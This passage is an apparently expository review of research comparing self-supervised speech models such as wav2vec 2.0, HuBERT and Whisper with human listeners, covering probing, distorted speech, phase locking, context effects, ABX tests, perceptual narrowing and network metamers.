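In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues tracked which speech features could be decoded from HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 as the models trained. They trained both models from scratch on 960 hours of English speech, saved copies at intervals from 100 to 650,000 weight updates, and trained separate probes on each of the 12 layers. The probes estimated pitch in hertz, whether the pitch was high or low for that speaker, where one speech sound ended and the next began, which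 syllable of a word was stressed, and which of 38 phonemes (the sound categories that distinguish words) was present.

| Property | Score early in training | Final score, HuBERT | Final score, wav2vec 2.0 | Best layer at the end (HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch in hertz | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1, 1 |
| Pitch relative to the speaker | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 7, 5 |
| Boundaries between sounds | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4, 1 |
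| Stressed syllable | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 7, 8 |
| Phoneme | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9, 8 |

The score for pitch in hertz is the share of the variation in pitch that the probe accounts for, and its early value was measured after 10,000 updates. The other scores are F1 scores, which are high only if the probe finds most cases and raises few false alarms. Their early values were measured after 100 updates, when the network had learned very little, so the early scores for boundaries and relative pitch mostly reflect information that passes through an almost untrained network. Only the phoneme identity score came almost entirely from training.

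Infants probably pick up pitch and rhythm before the sound categories of their language, so Tanibata and colleagues tested whether the networks would also learn pitch and stress before properties of individual speech sounds. They did not, since boundaries between sounds were available as early as pitch. The order of learning depended on how directly a probe could read each property from the audio.

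Pitch in hertz is harder to recover from the layers that identify phonemes best. In HuBERT, its score falls to about 0.69 in layer 8, where relative pitch is still easy to recover. This fits the idea that the middle layers turn a speaker's actual pitch into something less tied to the individual voice, as listeners must do to compare a man's intonation with a child's. But the probes do not show whether the networks use pitch to identify phonemes.

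The layer from which phonemes were easiest to recover also depended on the training targets. After 250,000 updates, it was layer 5 in HuBERT's first stage of training, which uses MFCC clusters as targets, and layer 9 in the second, which uses clusters of the network's own activity.

### Understanding distorted speech

Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested three speech recognisers, one of them self-supervised, with tasks that psychologists had designed for human listeners. These tasks removed parts of the spectrum, cut off the loudest or quietest parts of the waveform, smoothed out changes in energy over time or frequency, and added noise or competing talkers.

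Some recognisers behaved roughly like people on some tests, but all three used three properties of speech differently from people. The first is the spectrum. People can understand speech from quite different parts of it, for example after a band-pass filter has removed everything outside one range of frequencies. The second is temporal fine structure, the rapid oscillation of the sound within each frequency band. People can benefit from it in addition to the envelope, the slower rise and fall of the band's strength. The third is periodicity, the regular repetition that the vocal folds give to voiced sounds. Weerts and colleagues concluded that none of the recognisers could stand in for a human listener, although newer and more accurate ones tended to be closer. In the doctoral thesis *Features of hearing* (Weerts, 2021), Weerts adds that some may still help with narrower questions.

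A recogniser can fail on distorted speech because the distortion removed a cue it relied on, or because its training data included no such sounds. Listeners have years of experience with muffled voices and poor telephone lines. Agreement between people and machines is therefore informative when the distortion is unfamiliar to both.

*Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) compared four speech recognisers with different architectures to human listeners. Three took a spectrogram or MFCCs as input, and the fourth, wav2vec 2.0, took the waveform. All four got about 80% of words right in undistorted recordings. The researchers then cut the recordings into short windows, changed each window, and compared the models' performance curves with published results for people.

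| Distortion | People | Recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the sound samples within each window | Get worse as windows lengthen | Same pattern; speech unrecognisable at about 2 ms |
| Playing each window backwards | Near-perfect from 5 to 50 ms, partly successful beyond 100 ms | Similar pattern |
| Speeding up or slowing down | Cope up to a factor of 3 or 4, less well with fast speech | Same asymmetry |
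| Replacing some windows with noise or silence | Recover almost fully at intermediate window lengths | Differ from one another; wav2vec 2.0 is closest to people |
| Speeding up and inserting silence ("repackaging") | Silence restores understanding | Silence makes errors more frequent |

Adolfi and colleagues also made chimeras, which combine the envelope of speech with the fine structure of noise, or the reverse. With more frequency bands, people understand chimeras with a speech envelope better and those with speech fine structure worse, and the recognisers followed the same pattern. This is compatible with Weerts and colleagues' results, because Adolfi and colleagues compared the general shapes of the curves by eye and did not test whether the error rates matched.

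Adolfi and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the agreement. If speech carries most of its information at certain time scales, a distortion that destroys the information at those scales will impair any system that recognises speech, however it works inside. Repackaging is more informative because people and machines respond to it differently. In one version, a program speeds up each 250 ms of speech threefold, to about 83 ms, and then adds 167 ms of silence. Each piece is still sped up, but the pieces arrive at the original rate. Oded Ghitza and Steven Greenberg found in 2009 that such silences greatly improve people's understanding of fast speech, up to about the amount that restores the original duration. With more silence than that, understanding worsens again. None of the four recognisers improved at any speed, window length or amount of silence that Adolfi and colleagues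 tried.

One explanation is that rhythms in the brain set the pace at which listeners take in syllables, and the silences bring fast speech back into step with those rhythms. Another is that the silences restore the spacing of the sudden rises in loudness that mark syllables. Adolfi and colleagues argue that recognisers lack such mechanisms and that different training would not supply them. However, they did not retrain any recogniser on repackaged speech, and they also suggest that training on such distortions might close some of the gaps. The failure is well established for these four systems, but we don't yet know what causes it.

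### Which abilities need precise timing

Fine structure reaches the brain through the timing of nerve impulses. Fibres in the auditory nerve fire in step with the sound wave, which is called phase locking, up to about 3,000 to 5,000 Hz in the mammals physiologists have measured. Researchers have disputed for decades whether people use this timing for anything other than locating sounds. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, tested this with networks whose input was the simulated activity of 32,000 nerve fibres per ear. They made four versions of the simulated ear, in which phase locking faded out above 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz. The 50 Hz version removes nearly all the timing of fine structure but hardly changes each fibre's average firing rate.

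For each version, they trained ten network architectures to locate sounds, recognise 433 voices and recognise 794 words, all in realistic background noise. They then ran the networks through simulated listening experiments and measured how closely the pattern of results matched people's. None of the networks were trained on the human results.

| Task | Effect of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Limits with the most human-like behaviour |
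|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds | Average error 6.4 degrees larger | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising voices | 10.5 percentage points fewer correct | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz, about equally |
| Recognising words | 2.1 percentage points fewer correct | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz, about equally |

With the 3,000 Hz limit, the networks were better than people at using tiny differences in arrival time between the ears for high tones. When Saddler and McDermott forced the networks to process each ear separately for longer, as the brain does, the networks lost this advantage but were no worse at locating natural sounds in noise. People may therefore lack the ability because it would help them little.

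In the voice experiments, people and some of the networks clearly depended on pitch. People recognised familiar voices less often when the researchers raised or lowered the pitch. Networks with phase locking up to at least 320 Hz also got worse, but those limited to 50 Hz hardly did. The 50 Hz networks had not learned to depend on pitch, which made them more robust to the change but less like people. Shifting the pitch did not impair word recognition in people or in any of the networks. Because the people heard celebrities and the networks heard voices from their training, only the patterns of results are comparable.

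A distortion may also remove more than its designers intended. Kathryn Hopkins and Brian Moore replaced the sound in high-frequency bands of speech with steady tones that kept only the envelope. Restoring the original sound helped people understand speech in noise, even in bands up to about 4,000 Hz, which suggested that they used fine structure at those frequencies. But Saddler and McDermott's 1,000 Hz networks also benefited from restored bands well above 1,000 Hz, where their simulated nerves could not carry fine structure. The benefit may instead have come from restoring harmonics that the tones had disrupted. These harmonics give a voice its pitch, which helps to separate it from the noise.

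This effect was larger in networks trained to recognise both words and voices (5.8 dB) than in those trained only on words (4.1 dB). People may therefore use precise timing to understand words partly because they rely on the same auditory processing for other tasks. That could also explain some of the differences Weerts and colleagues found, since a recogniser trained only to transcribe gains little from precise timing. Saddler and McDermott trained their networks with labels, so the results concern which cues are useful for a task, not which ones a network would learn from unlabelled sound.

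### Newer recognisers and listeners' mistakes

Recognisers have become much more accurate since the tests of 2021 and 2022. The University of Zurich reports that Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper with native British listeners on speech in steady noise or pub noise, recorded with and without a face mask. Whisper large-v3 did better than the listeners, with one exception. This advantage does not hold for all speech and noise. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played forty Arabic sentences in aircraft-boarding noise to people, Whisper and the commercial service TurboScribe. The two systems did nearly as well as people in moderate noise but got much worse in severe noise. Blind listeners still understood 85% when the noise had ten times the power of the speech.

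A system's mistakes reveal more about how it uses cues than its overall accuracy does. In *On the benefits of self-supervised learned speech representations for predicting human phonetic misperceptions*, Cuervo and Marxer (2023) trained classifiers to predict which sounds listeners got wrong in 3,207 English words heard in noise. At least six of 15 listeners had misheard each word in the same way. The classifiers made their predictions from descriptions of the clean and noisy recordings.

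A classifier trained on people's mistakes predicted which sounds they would confuse with an F1 score of 0.795 when given activity from wav2vec 2.0, and 0.710 when given a spectrogram modelled on the ear. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 with transcripts lowered the score to 0.780, and more fine-tuning on the noisy words lowered it to 0.766. Cuervo and Marxer suggest that learning to transcribe makes a network ignore the uncertainty that noise creates. Because the classifier learned from people's mistakes, the result shows that the network's activity contains information about which sounds people will confuse, but not that wav2vec 2.0 would misidentify the same words.

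### The influence of neighbouring sounds

What people report hearing also depends on the sounds before and after. If the same piece of audio sounds like *r* in one word and *l* in another, the difference cannot come from how the listener weighs its acoustic properties, so effects of this kind need separate tests.

English words can begin with *tr* and *sl* but not with *tl* or *sr*. Dominic Massaro and Michael Cohen showed in the 1980s that listeners accordingly lean towards *r* for an ambiguous sound after *t*, and towards *l* after *s*. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, repeated the experiment with wav2vec 2.0. They used two synthetic voices to make series of sounds that change from *lih* to *rih* in eleven steps, numbered 0 to 10, and put *t*, *s* or *v* in front. For each sound they compared the network's activity with its activity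 for the clear *l* and the clear *r* at the ends of the series:

similarity to *r* = 1 − D(r) / (D(r) + D(l))

D is the distance between two patterns of activity. If a sound is 0.1 from the clear *r* and 0.3 from the clear *l*, its similarity to *r* is 0.75.

After fine-tuning, the network switched from *l* to *r* once, near the middle of the series. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema suggest that it may use cues similar to people's, but the single switch is weak evidence for this. The synthesiser changed all the properties that separate *l* from *r* at the same time, so the test cannot show whether the network used the third formant or something else.

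The evidence for an effect of context is better. The switch came at step 4 after *t* and at step 6 after *s*, a bias in the same direction as in people. The effect first appeared around the fourth of the network's 12 upper layers. A weaker effect was present before any training with transcripts, but not in a network with random weights or one trained on recordings without speech. The network therefore learned the effect from speech, although tests with two voices and one pair of consonants do not show that it learned the general rules of English.

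A test on Mandarin gave a different result. Mandarin distinguishes words by tone, and the pitch of a tone depends on the one before. Tone 3 is low and falling, but after a tone that ends high it starts higher, which makes it resemble Tone 4, a high falling tone. Listeners compensate by reporting an ambiguous syllable as Tone 3 more often after a tone that ends high (Tone 1 or 2), and as Tone 4 more often after one that ends low (Tone 4). When they hear the syllable alone, their answers fall in between.

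Kirby and colleagues took two-syllable sequences from 40 speakers and changed the pitch of the second syllable in 14 steps from Tone 4 to Tone 3, producing about 192,000 test sounds. They compared a wav2vec 2.0 network trained on 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin with a version fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed speech. By the same similarity measure, the original network showed no compensation in any layer. The fine-tuned network shifted slightly towards Tone 3 after Tone 1, but it treated Tone 2 like Tone 4, whereas people treat it like Tone 1.

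Results from probes were more favourable. The probes distinguished natural Tone 3 and Tone 4 syllables with 82% accuracy in the lowest layer and up to 99% in the upper layers. On the test sounds, their classifications shifted with the preceding tone and were most like people's in layer 8 of the fine-tuned network. But when the syllable was presented alone, neither network's probes switched clearly between the tones, and those on the fine-tuned network favoured Tone 4 regardless of pitch. Kirby and colleagues had trained the probes on syllables within whole sentences, so isolated syllables may have been too unlike the training data.

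They suggest that compensation is harder to learn for tones than for *l* and *r* because pitch also varies with the speaker, the intonation and the neighbouring consonants. Tanibata and colleagues found that pitch is among the easiest properties to recover from wav2vec 2.0, though their networks learned from English. Together, these results suggest that a network can contain detailed information about pitch without adjusting for context as listeners do.

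People also tend to hear an ambiguous sound as whichever one makes a real word. In a bachelor's thesis, Dawid (2026) tested fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 for this bias, using sounds between *t* and *d* that could be heard as "task" or "dask", and as "dash" or "tash". The model showed the bias only weakly in its last layer, and showed the opposite bias in the layer before it.

When a cough or a burst of noise replaces one speech sound in a word, listeners usually report that the word is intact, but they notice the gap if silence replaces the sound. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, tested whether wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3 also fill in missing sounds. They used 30 words, such as "taxonomy", and 30 invented words, such as "nastonomy". In each, they overlaid one consonant with noise or replaced it with noise, a long silence, or a shorter silence that left traces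 of the consonant in the neighbouring sounds. They then used probes to try to recover from the models where and how the mouth forms the consonant, and whether it is voiced.

Both networks did worst when noise replaced a consonant. The odds that the probe correctly identified where in the mouth the consonant is made were about 2.4 times as high with a long silence as with noise in wav2vec 2.0, and 4.4 times as high in Whisper. In people, by contrast, noise makes the missing sound seem present. The probes often mistook the noise for a hissing consonant such as *s*, which accounted for 74% of the errors in wav2vec 2.0 and 56% in Whisper. Both networks did better with the shorter silence, which shows that their activity reflects the traces a consonant leaves in the sounds around it. Real words helped wav2vec 2.0, as they help people, but made no difference to Whisper.

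The reversal may partly come from the method. Listeners in these experiments can report a consonant covered by noise, but the probes had to assign every stretch of sound a place and manner of articulation, with no option for noise. A closer comparison would test whether the recognisers transcribe the word correctly and can tell a covered consonant from a missing one.

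## Do speech models acquire the perception of a native listener?

In the tests with *l* and *r* and with Mandarin tones, the listeners' language influenced how they heard an ambiguous sound. Language also affects which sounds people can tell apart. Native speakers of Japanese often confuse the English words "rock" and "lock", and English speakers have trouble distinguishing the French words *rue* (street) and *roue* (wheel). These difficulties can persist even after extensive training. A speech network that matched native listeners would confuse the same foreign sounds as native speakers of its training language.

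People begin to have trouble distinguishing foreign speech sounds before they can talk. At 6 to 8 months, infants learning American English and infants learning Japanese distinguish English *r* and *l* about equally well, but by 10 to 12 months the American infants do better. In one common test, an experimenter repeats a sound until the infant loses interest, then changes it and measures whether the infant looks longer. Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* that infants generally get worse at distinguishing foreign vowels by 6 to 8 months and foreign consonants by 10 to 12 months, while getting better at distinguishing native sounds. Psychologists call this change perceptual narrowing, and it has exceptions.

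A model can reproduce infants' gains on their native language without their losses on foreign ones. Suppose it starts at 70% correct on both its training language and a foreign one, and training raises these scores to 85% and 78%. It then has a native-language advantage, but its foreign score would have to fall below 70% to reproduce the infant pattern.

### The ABX test

Researchers often compare people and models with the ABX test. A participant hears three recordings, A, B and X. A and B are syllables that differ in one phone, such as "pap" and "pip", and X is another recording of one of those two syllables. The participant decides whether X is more like A or B. Guessing is correct 50% of the time.

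For a model, a program compares the activity that the three recordings produce. Because the recordings differ in length, the program first applies dynamic time warping, which stretches them in time until their most similar moments line up. It then combines the distances between matched moments into one distance, D. The model's score for the triplet is

Δ = D(other, X) − D(target, X)

where the target is the recording with the same phones as X. If Δ is above zero, the model is correct. Here is an invented example in which X is "pap" and D is the average distance:

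| Moment in X | Distance from "pap" (target) | Distance from "pip" (other) |
|---|---|---|
| First *p* | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Early vowel | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Late vowel | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Final *p* | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Δ is 0.20, so the model is correct. If the voice in X were much more like the voice in the "pip" recording, the second average could fall below 0.15 and the model would be wrong.

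Unlike a probe, the ABX test needs no extra training. But it weights everything in the model's activity equally, including the speaker's voice, much as Cai and colleagues' angle measure did for images. A probe can therefore recover a contrast that the ABX test misses.

### French and English listeners

Millet and Dunbar used the test to compare CPC, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT with people. Their human data came from Perceptimatic, a public collection of listening experiments with 259 French speakers and 280 English speakers. The experiments used 4,231 triplets covering 662 phone contrasts from French, English, Brazilian Portuguese, Turkish, Estonian and German.

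Each network was trained on about 600 hours of French, English, or sounds without human voices, such as music and animal noises. DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, was trained on the same speech with phonemic transcripts, and MFCCs served as a baseline. The table gives the share of triplets that listeners and models got right in their native or training language.

| | French extracts | English extracts | French vowels | English vowels |
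|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| MFCCs | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| DeepSpeech | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| CPC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| HuBERT | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained without speech | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The extracts are three phones long and come from running speech, while the vowels are in invented words read aloud. The networks trained on speech matched or beat the listeners on the extracts. Wav2vec 2.0 did no better than MFCCs when trained on other sounds, so its advantage came from training on speech.

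A network can score as well as people but make its errors on different contrasts. Millet and Dunbar first used Δ to predict whether each participant answered each triplet correctly. The self-supervised networks predicted this about as well as DeepSpeech, and wav2vec 2.0 did slightly better for French listeners. Millet and Dunbar then averaged Δ and the listeners' accuracy over all the triplets that tested the same contrast, and compared how the two ranked the contrasts. DeepSpeech matched the listeners' ranking best, and the self-supervised networks matched it less well than MFCCs did.

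The two results are compatible, as an invented case with two contrasts and four triplets shows:

| | Listeners correct | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast 1, clear recording | 95% | 0.30 |
| Contrast 1, unclear recording | 60% | 0.10 |
| Contrast 2, clear recording | 90% | 0.35 |
| Contrast 2, unclear recording | 55% | 0.12 |

Across the four triplets, the rank correlation between Δ and accuracy is 0.6. But listeners do better on contrast 1 (77.5% against 72.5%), while the model's average Δ is higher for contrast 2 (0.235 against 0.20). This pattern matches Millet and Dunbar's conclusion that self-supervised networks capture the difficulty of individual recordings but miss the consistent difficulty of particular contrasts.

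To measure the effect of the native language, they subtracted the English-trained model's average Δ for each contrast from the French-trained model's. They did the same for the accuracies of the two groups of listeners and correlated the two sets of differences. Across all contrasts, CPC did about as well as DeepSpeech at predicting how the groups differed. It did much worse on vowels chosen to bring out the differences between French and English listeners. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT showed hardly any native-language effect.

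Millet and Dunbar analysed the layer of each network that agreed best with people. This choice favours the networks, so their failure on contrasts is more convincing than their success on single triplets. CPC was much smaller than the other two networks, used only past sound and did not mask its input, and any of these differences could explain its advantage.

### Hindi consonants and clicks

An average over hundreds of contrasts can hide human-like behaviour on a few of them. *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities* (Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests contrasts whose difficulty for English speakers is well known. Where English has *t* and *d*, Hindi has eight consonants, which differ in place, voicing and aspiration. Place is the position of the tongue, which touches the teeth for dental consonants and curls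 back for retroflex ones. Aspiration is the puff of breath that follows the *t* in "top" but not the one in "stop". English speakers have the most trouble with place, some with voicing and the least with aspiration.

Rodriguez and colleagues compared a wav2vec 2.0 network trained on about 1,000 hours of English with one that was then trained on a further 4,200 hours of Hindi. They trained probes to identify phones from each network's activity. The Hindi-trained network was 10% more accurate on Hindi, and the English-trained one was 3% more accurate on English. When the probes had to distinguish two Hindi consonants that differed in a single property, the two networks did equally well on place of articulation and on voicing, but the Hindi-trained network was 25% more accurate on aspiration.

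This is almost the reverse of the human pattern. The English-trained network was at a disadvantage on the distinction that English speakers find easiest, but not on the two they find harder. So a native-language advantage in a network's overall score does not show that the network has the same difficulties as a native listener.

However, the probes learned from labelled Hindi examples of 768 numbers each, so they could use any trace of the difference between dental and retroflex consonants, even one too faint to affect a listener. An ABX test on the same contrasts would be closer to the human task. The Hindi-trained network also started from the English one, so Rodriguez and colleagues suggest it may be better thought of as bilingual.

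In *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants*, Taguchi, Le Ferrand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on Glui and West !Xoon, two southern African languages with many click consonants, which most languages lack. The fine-tuned networks recognised clicks more accurately than other sounds, although click languages are rare in the data used for the original training. Taguchi and colleagues conclude that self-supervised learning generalises across human speech sounds. But clicks are also an exception to perceptual narrowing in people. Catherine Best, Gerald McRoberts and Nomathemba Sithole reported in 1988 that English-speaking adults and English-learning infants distinguish Zulu clicks well. The result therefore does not show that the networks differ from human listeners, and the networks may also have learned the clicks during fine-tuning.

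### Learning without phonetic categories

The usual explanation of narrowing is that infants learn the phonetic categories of their language, roughly its consonants and vowels, and then hear foreign sounds as members of those categories. A Japanese listener would hear English *r* and *l* as versions of one Japanese consonant. In *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a system could show the same effect without such categories.

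Their model describes speech every 10 milliseconds with 39 numbers: 13 MFCCs and measures of how fast they are changing. The training program fits overlapping bell-shaped clusters to these descriptions and determines the number of clusters from the data. The model then represents a new sound by the probability that it belongs to each cluster.

Clustering can lose a contrast between sounds, as a simplified case shows in which sounds vary only in the height of the third formant (low for English *r*, high for *l*). A model trained on English might have a cluster for each sound, so that it represents *r* as (0.95, 0.05) and *l* as (0.05, 0.95). If a model trained on Japanese had one broad cluster covering both, it would represent each of them as (1), and the distance between them would be zero.

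Schatz and colleagues trained models on between 9 and 20 hours of read or spontaneous speech in English or Japanese. Of 1,295 phone contrasts, 81.7% were easier to tell apart for the model trained on the language the contrast came from. The Japanese-trained models were much worse than the English-trained ones at telling *r* from *l*, but not at telling apart the sounds at the start of "wet" and "yet". The difference for *r* and *l* appeared after only one hour of training speech and grew with more.

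The clusters were not phonetic categories. The models had 10 to 20 times as many clusters as the language has phonemes, and each cluster was active for about a quarter of the length of a phoneme. The middle of a word's middle phone fell into about two different clusters when one speaker repeated the word ten times, and about three with ten speakers. The Japanese-trained models' trouble with *r* and *l* must therefore come from something other than phonetic categories.

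This shows that clustering short stretches of sound can produce a native-language effect, but not that infants learn this way. Schatz and colleagues compared the direction of the effect with infant data for one contrast and didn't try to match its size. They also compared models trained on different languages with each other, so their results don't show that training made the Japanese models worse at distinguishing *r* from *l* than they were at the start, as narrowing would require. They trained the models on adult speech recorded with good microphones, which is cleaner than what infants hear.

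Feldman and colleagues add evidence from infants. If categories caused narrowing, other signs of category knowledge should appear at the same age. One such sign is a sharp border when people label a series of sounds running from *b* to *p*. The few studies that measured this in infants learning English found very gradual borders, which sharpen mainly between the ages of 3 and 7. Infants distinguish sounds best near the border between *b* and *p*, but so do some other animals, and an analysis of many infant studies found no evidence that this peak sharpens in the first year. Feldman and colleagues propose that infants first learn which differences between sounds matter and form categories later. They present this as a serious alternative and don't claim to have refuted early categories.

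### Changing only the objective

Comparisons of CPC with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT mix the effects of the training objective with those of network size and design. Yoo (2026), in *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing*, changed the objective while keeping the network and data fixed. The network had four layers and about 7 million weights, and took a mel spectrogram as input. Under the reconstruction objective, it learned to fill in the values of hidden frames, which made up 15% of the spectrogram. Under the prediction objective, it learned to pick out the next frame from a set of candidates, as in CPC. The data were recordings of parents speaking English to young children.

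Yoo trained ten networks with each objective, each with a different random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and other random choices, so networks with identical settings end up slightly different. The ABX test used 5,000 triplets per language. Compared with an untrained network, reconstruction lowered the first-layer score by an average of 0.006 for English and 0.016 for Mandarin, while prediction raised it by an average of 0.019 for English and 0.035 for Mandarin. The Mandarin score fell in all ten reconstruction networks and rose in all ten prediction networks.

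Further measurements compared the trained networks with the spectrogram itself:

| Input to the ABX test | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 0.733 | 0.731 |
| First layer after reconstruction | 0.720 | 0.708 |
| First layer after prediction | 0.742 | 0.758 |

Training models to reconstruct speech made the contrasts harder to distinguish than they were in the input. Training them to predict speech made the contrasts easier to distinguish, but it helped more with foreign contrasts than native ones, the opposite of what happens in infants.

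The losses under reconstruction can't be mainly perceptual narrowing, because they also affect native sounds, although a smaller part of them does depend on the training language. As expected from narrowing, scores fell by 0.046 on Mandarin contrasts that English lacks, such as those between tones, and by only 0.014 on those that English shares. But Yoo also trained reconstruction networks on read speech in English, French or Mandarin, and the Mandarin scores fell whatever the training language, by 0.047 even after training on Mandarin. Training on the language of the test reduced the loss by an average of 0.022 across the three languages.

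Yoo then tried six other configurations, most of them based on a theory of how infants specialise. None raised the English score while lowering the Mandarin one:

| Training objective | Change for English | Change for Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to group recordings of the same word | +0.037 | +0.056 |
| Predict word meanings, alongside another objective | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| Replace activity with the nearest of a set of learned prototypes | −0.045 | −0.056 |
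| Match a slowly changing copy of the network | −0.098 | −0.070 |
| Group words and use prototypes | −0.101 | −0.096 |
| Predict word meanings only | −0.152 | −0.148 |

Yoo argues that one objective moves both languages in the same direction because the two share the same activity. To produce narrowing, training would need a signal indicating which contrasts matter in the native language. This is plausible, but six failures do not prove it, and each result comes from one or a few seeds.

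The networks were also trained on only 11 hours of speech (10,000 updates on four one-second clips each). Simulations by Marvin Lavechin and colleagues use 3,200 hours to represent the speech an infant hears in three years, so 11 hours would be about four days' worth. Yoo points out that both objectives had the same amount of data, so the small scale cannot explain the difference between them. It could still explain why scores fell, because reconstruction might lower scores at first and raise them with longer training. Even the prediction networks improved on the raw spectrogram by less than 0.03.

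Yoo's most useful result for other researchers may be that three networks per condition, a common number in studies of this kind, can be too few. Yoo used ten seeds and repeated the statistical tests on all 120 possible sets of three. The tests detected the difference between the objectives in every set, but they detected the fall in Mandarin under reconstruction in only 84% of them. They detected that Mandarin overtakes English under prediction in only 70%, though this effect is clear with all ten seeds. It was not significant in Yoo's own first three seeds (p = 0.073). A study with three seeds that reports no narrowing may therefore have missed a small effect.

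### Objective, data or meaning

The objective clearly affects what a network learns about foreign sounds, but the evidence does not explain the differences between existing speech networks. Yoo describes wav2vec 2.0 as a reconstruction network, yet the network's loss is more like that of CPC. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) shows that HuBERT matches phoneme and word identity more closely because its training is restarted with targets from its own activity, rather than because of the form of its loss. Training wav2vec 2.0 for as many updates did not reproduce the effect. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that new targets of this kind changed when and where six networks trained on Dutch acquired linguistic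 structure. Neither study tested whether the networks lose foreign contrasts.

Too little training data is a weaker explanation. Millet and Dunbar also tested networks trained on 960 hours of English or 4,500 hours of French. These predicted human answers slightly better, but still did worse than MFCCs on whole contrasts. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews simulations in which Lavechin and colleagues trained a version of CPC on 50 to 3,200 hours of English or French audiobooks. Its accuracy on native contrasts rose from 75% after 50 hours to over 81% after 3,200, and was always higher than on foreign ones. But accuracy on foreign contrasts also rose steadily. The test included every contrast in the foreign language, even those shared with the native one, whereas infant researchers usually choose contrasts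 that the native language lacks. The average could therefore have hidden losses on some foreign contrasts.

The kind of speech used for training also matters. When Lavechin and colleagues trained the same model on recordings from children's homes, it showed no native-language advantage. They recovered part of the advantage by helping the model separate speech from other sounds and distinguish speakers. Yoo found that the Mandarin loss under reconstruction was 3.6 times as large with read speech as with speech to children. An effect found with audiobooks may therefore be weak evidence about learning from the speech infants hear.

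A lack of phonetic categories could explain why the networks differ from adults. In Millet and Dunbar's study, DeepSpeech trained on phonemic transcripts showed the clearest native-language effect and predicted listeners better than a version trained on ordinary spelling. The phoneme recognisers that Schatz and colleagues trained for comparison also showed a larger gap between English and Japanese than the clustering models. But infants have no transcripts, and Feldman and colleagues argue that their perception narrows to their native language before they have categories. A model without categories could therefore match the infants in Schatz and colleagues' comparison without matching the adults tested in Perceptimatic.

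Meaning might supply the signal that Yoo's networks lacked, because a difference between sounds matters in a language when it changes which word a speaker has said. Yoo's two attempts to teach word meanings failed, possibly because the fixed list of numbers representing each meaning was too coarse to identify individual contrasts. Räsänen describes networks that learn meaning without transcripts, by matching spoken sentences to pictures. They learn to distinguish phonemes first, then words, and then which words go with which objects. Yoo suggests trying pictures next, to see whether they make a network lose foreign contrasts.

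People also usually become less able to learn new speech sounds with age, and standard training has no such decline. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained HuBERT on speech to children in one language and then switched to another. The networks that switched to English late distinguished English phones at least as well as those that switched early, though none matched a network trained only on English. People who stop hearing their first language early in childhood are the most likely to lose it, but the networks lost more English the longer they had trained on it before the switch. Koga and colleagues take this as consistent with an inborn decline in the brain's capacity to change. They ran only two seeds per condition, fewer than the three that often proved too few in Yoo's tests.

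## Are inputs that seem the same to a network the same to people?

Metamers are physically different inputs that an observer treats as the same. The idea comes from colour matching. All observers have metamers, because seeing and hearing discard part of what reaches the eye and ear. For example, a Japanese listener who cannot tell "rock" from "lock" treats two different sounds as the same.

Light usually contains many wavelengths, but the eye reduces it to the responses of three types of cone. Suppose that a pure yellow light raises the response of the L cones by 1.0 and the M cones by 0.9, a green light raises them by 0.6 and 0.8, and a red light by 0.4 and 0.1, and that all three lights hardly affect the S cones (the numbers are invented). Green and red together then give 1.0 and 0.9, so the mixture looks the same as the yellow light, although it contains no yellow wavelength. Colour screens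 depend on this effect. If lights that match in a model of the cones look different to people, the model is wrong.

### Making metamers of a network

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, applied the same reasoning to neural networks. The procedure begins with a photograph or a recording of speech and measures how strongly each unit in one chosen layer responds to it. A program then feeds random noise to the network and adjusts the pixels or sound samples in small steps to reduce

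‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the list of responses to the original, A′ is the list of responses to the adjusted noise, and the bars stand for the length of a list. The network's weights stay fixed. If each layer works only from the output of the one before, an input that matches the original at one layer also matches it at every later layer, including the network's final answer. Responses in earlier layers can differ.

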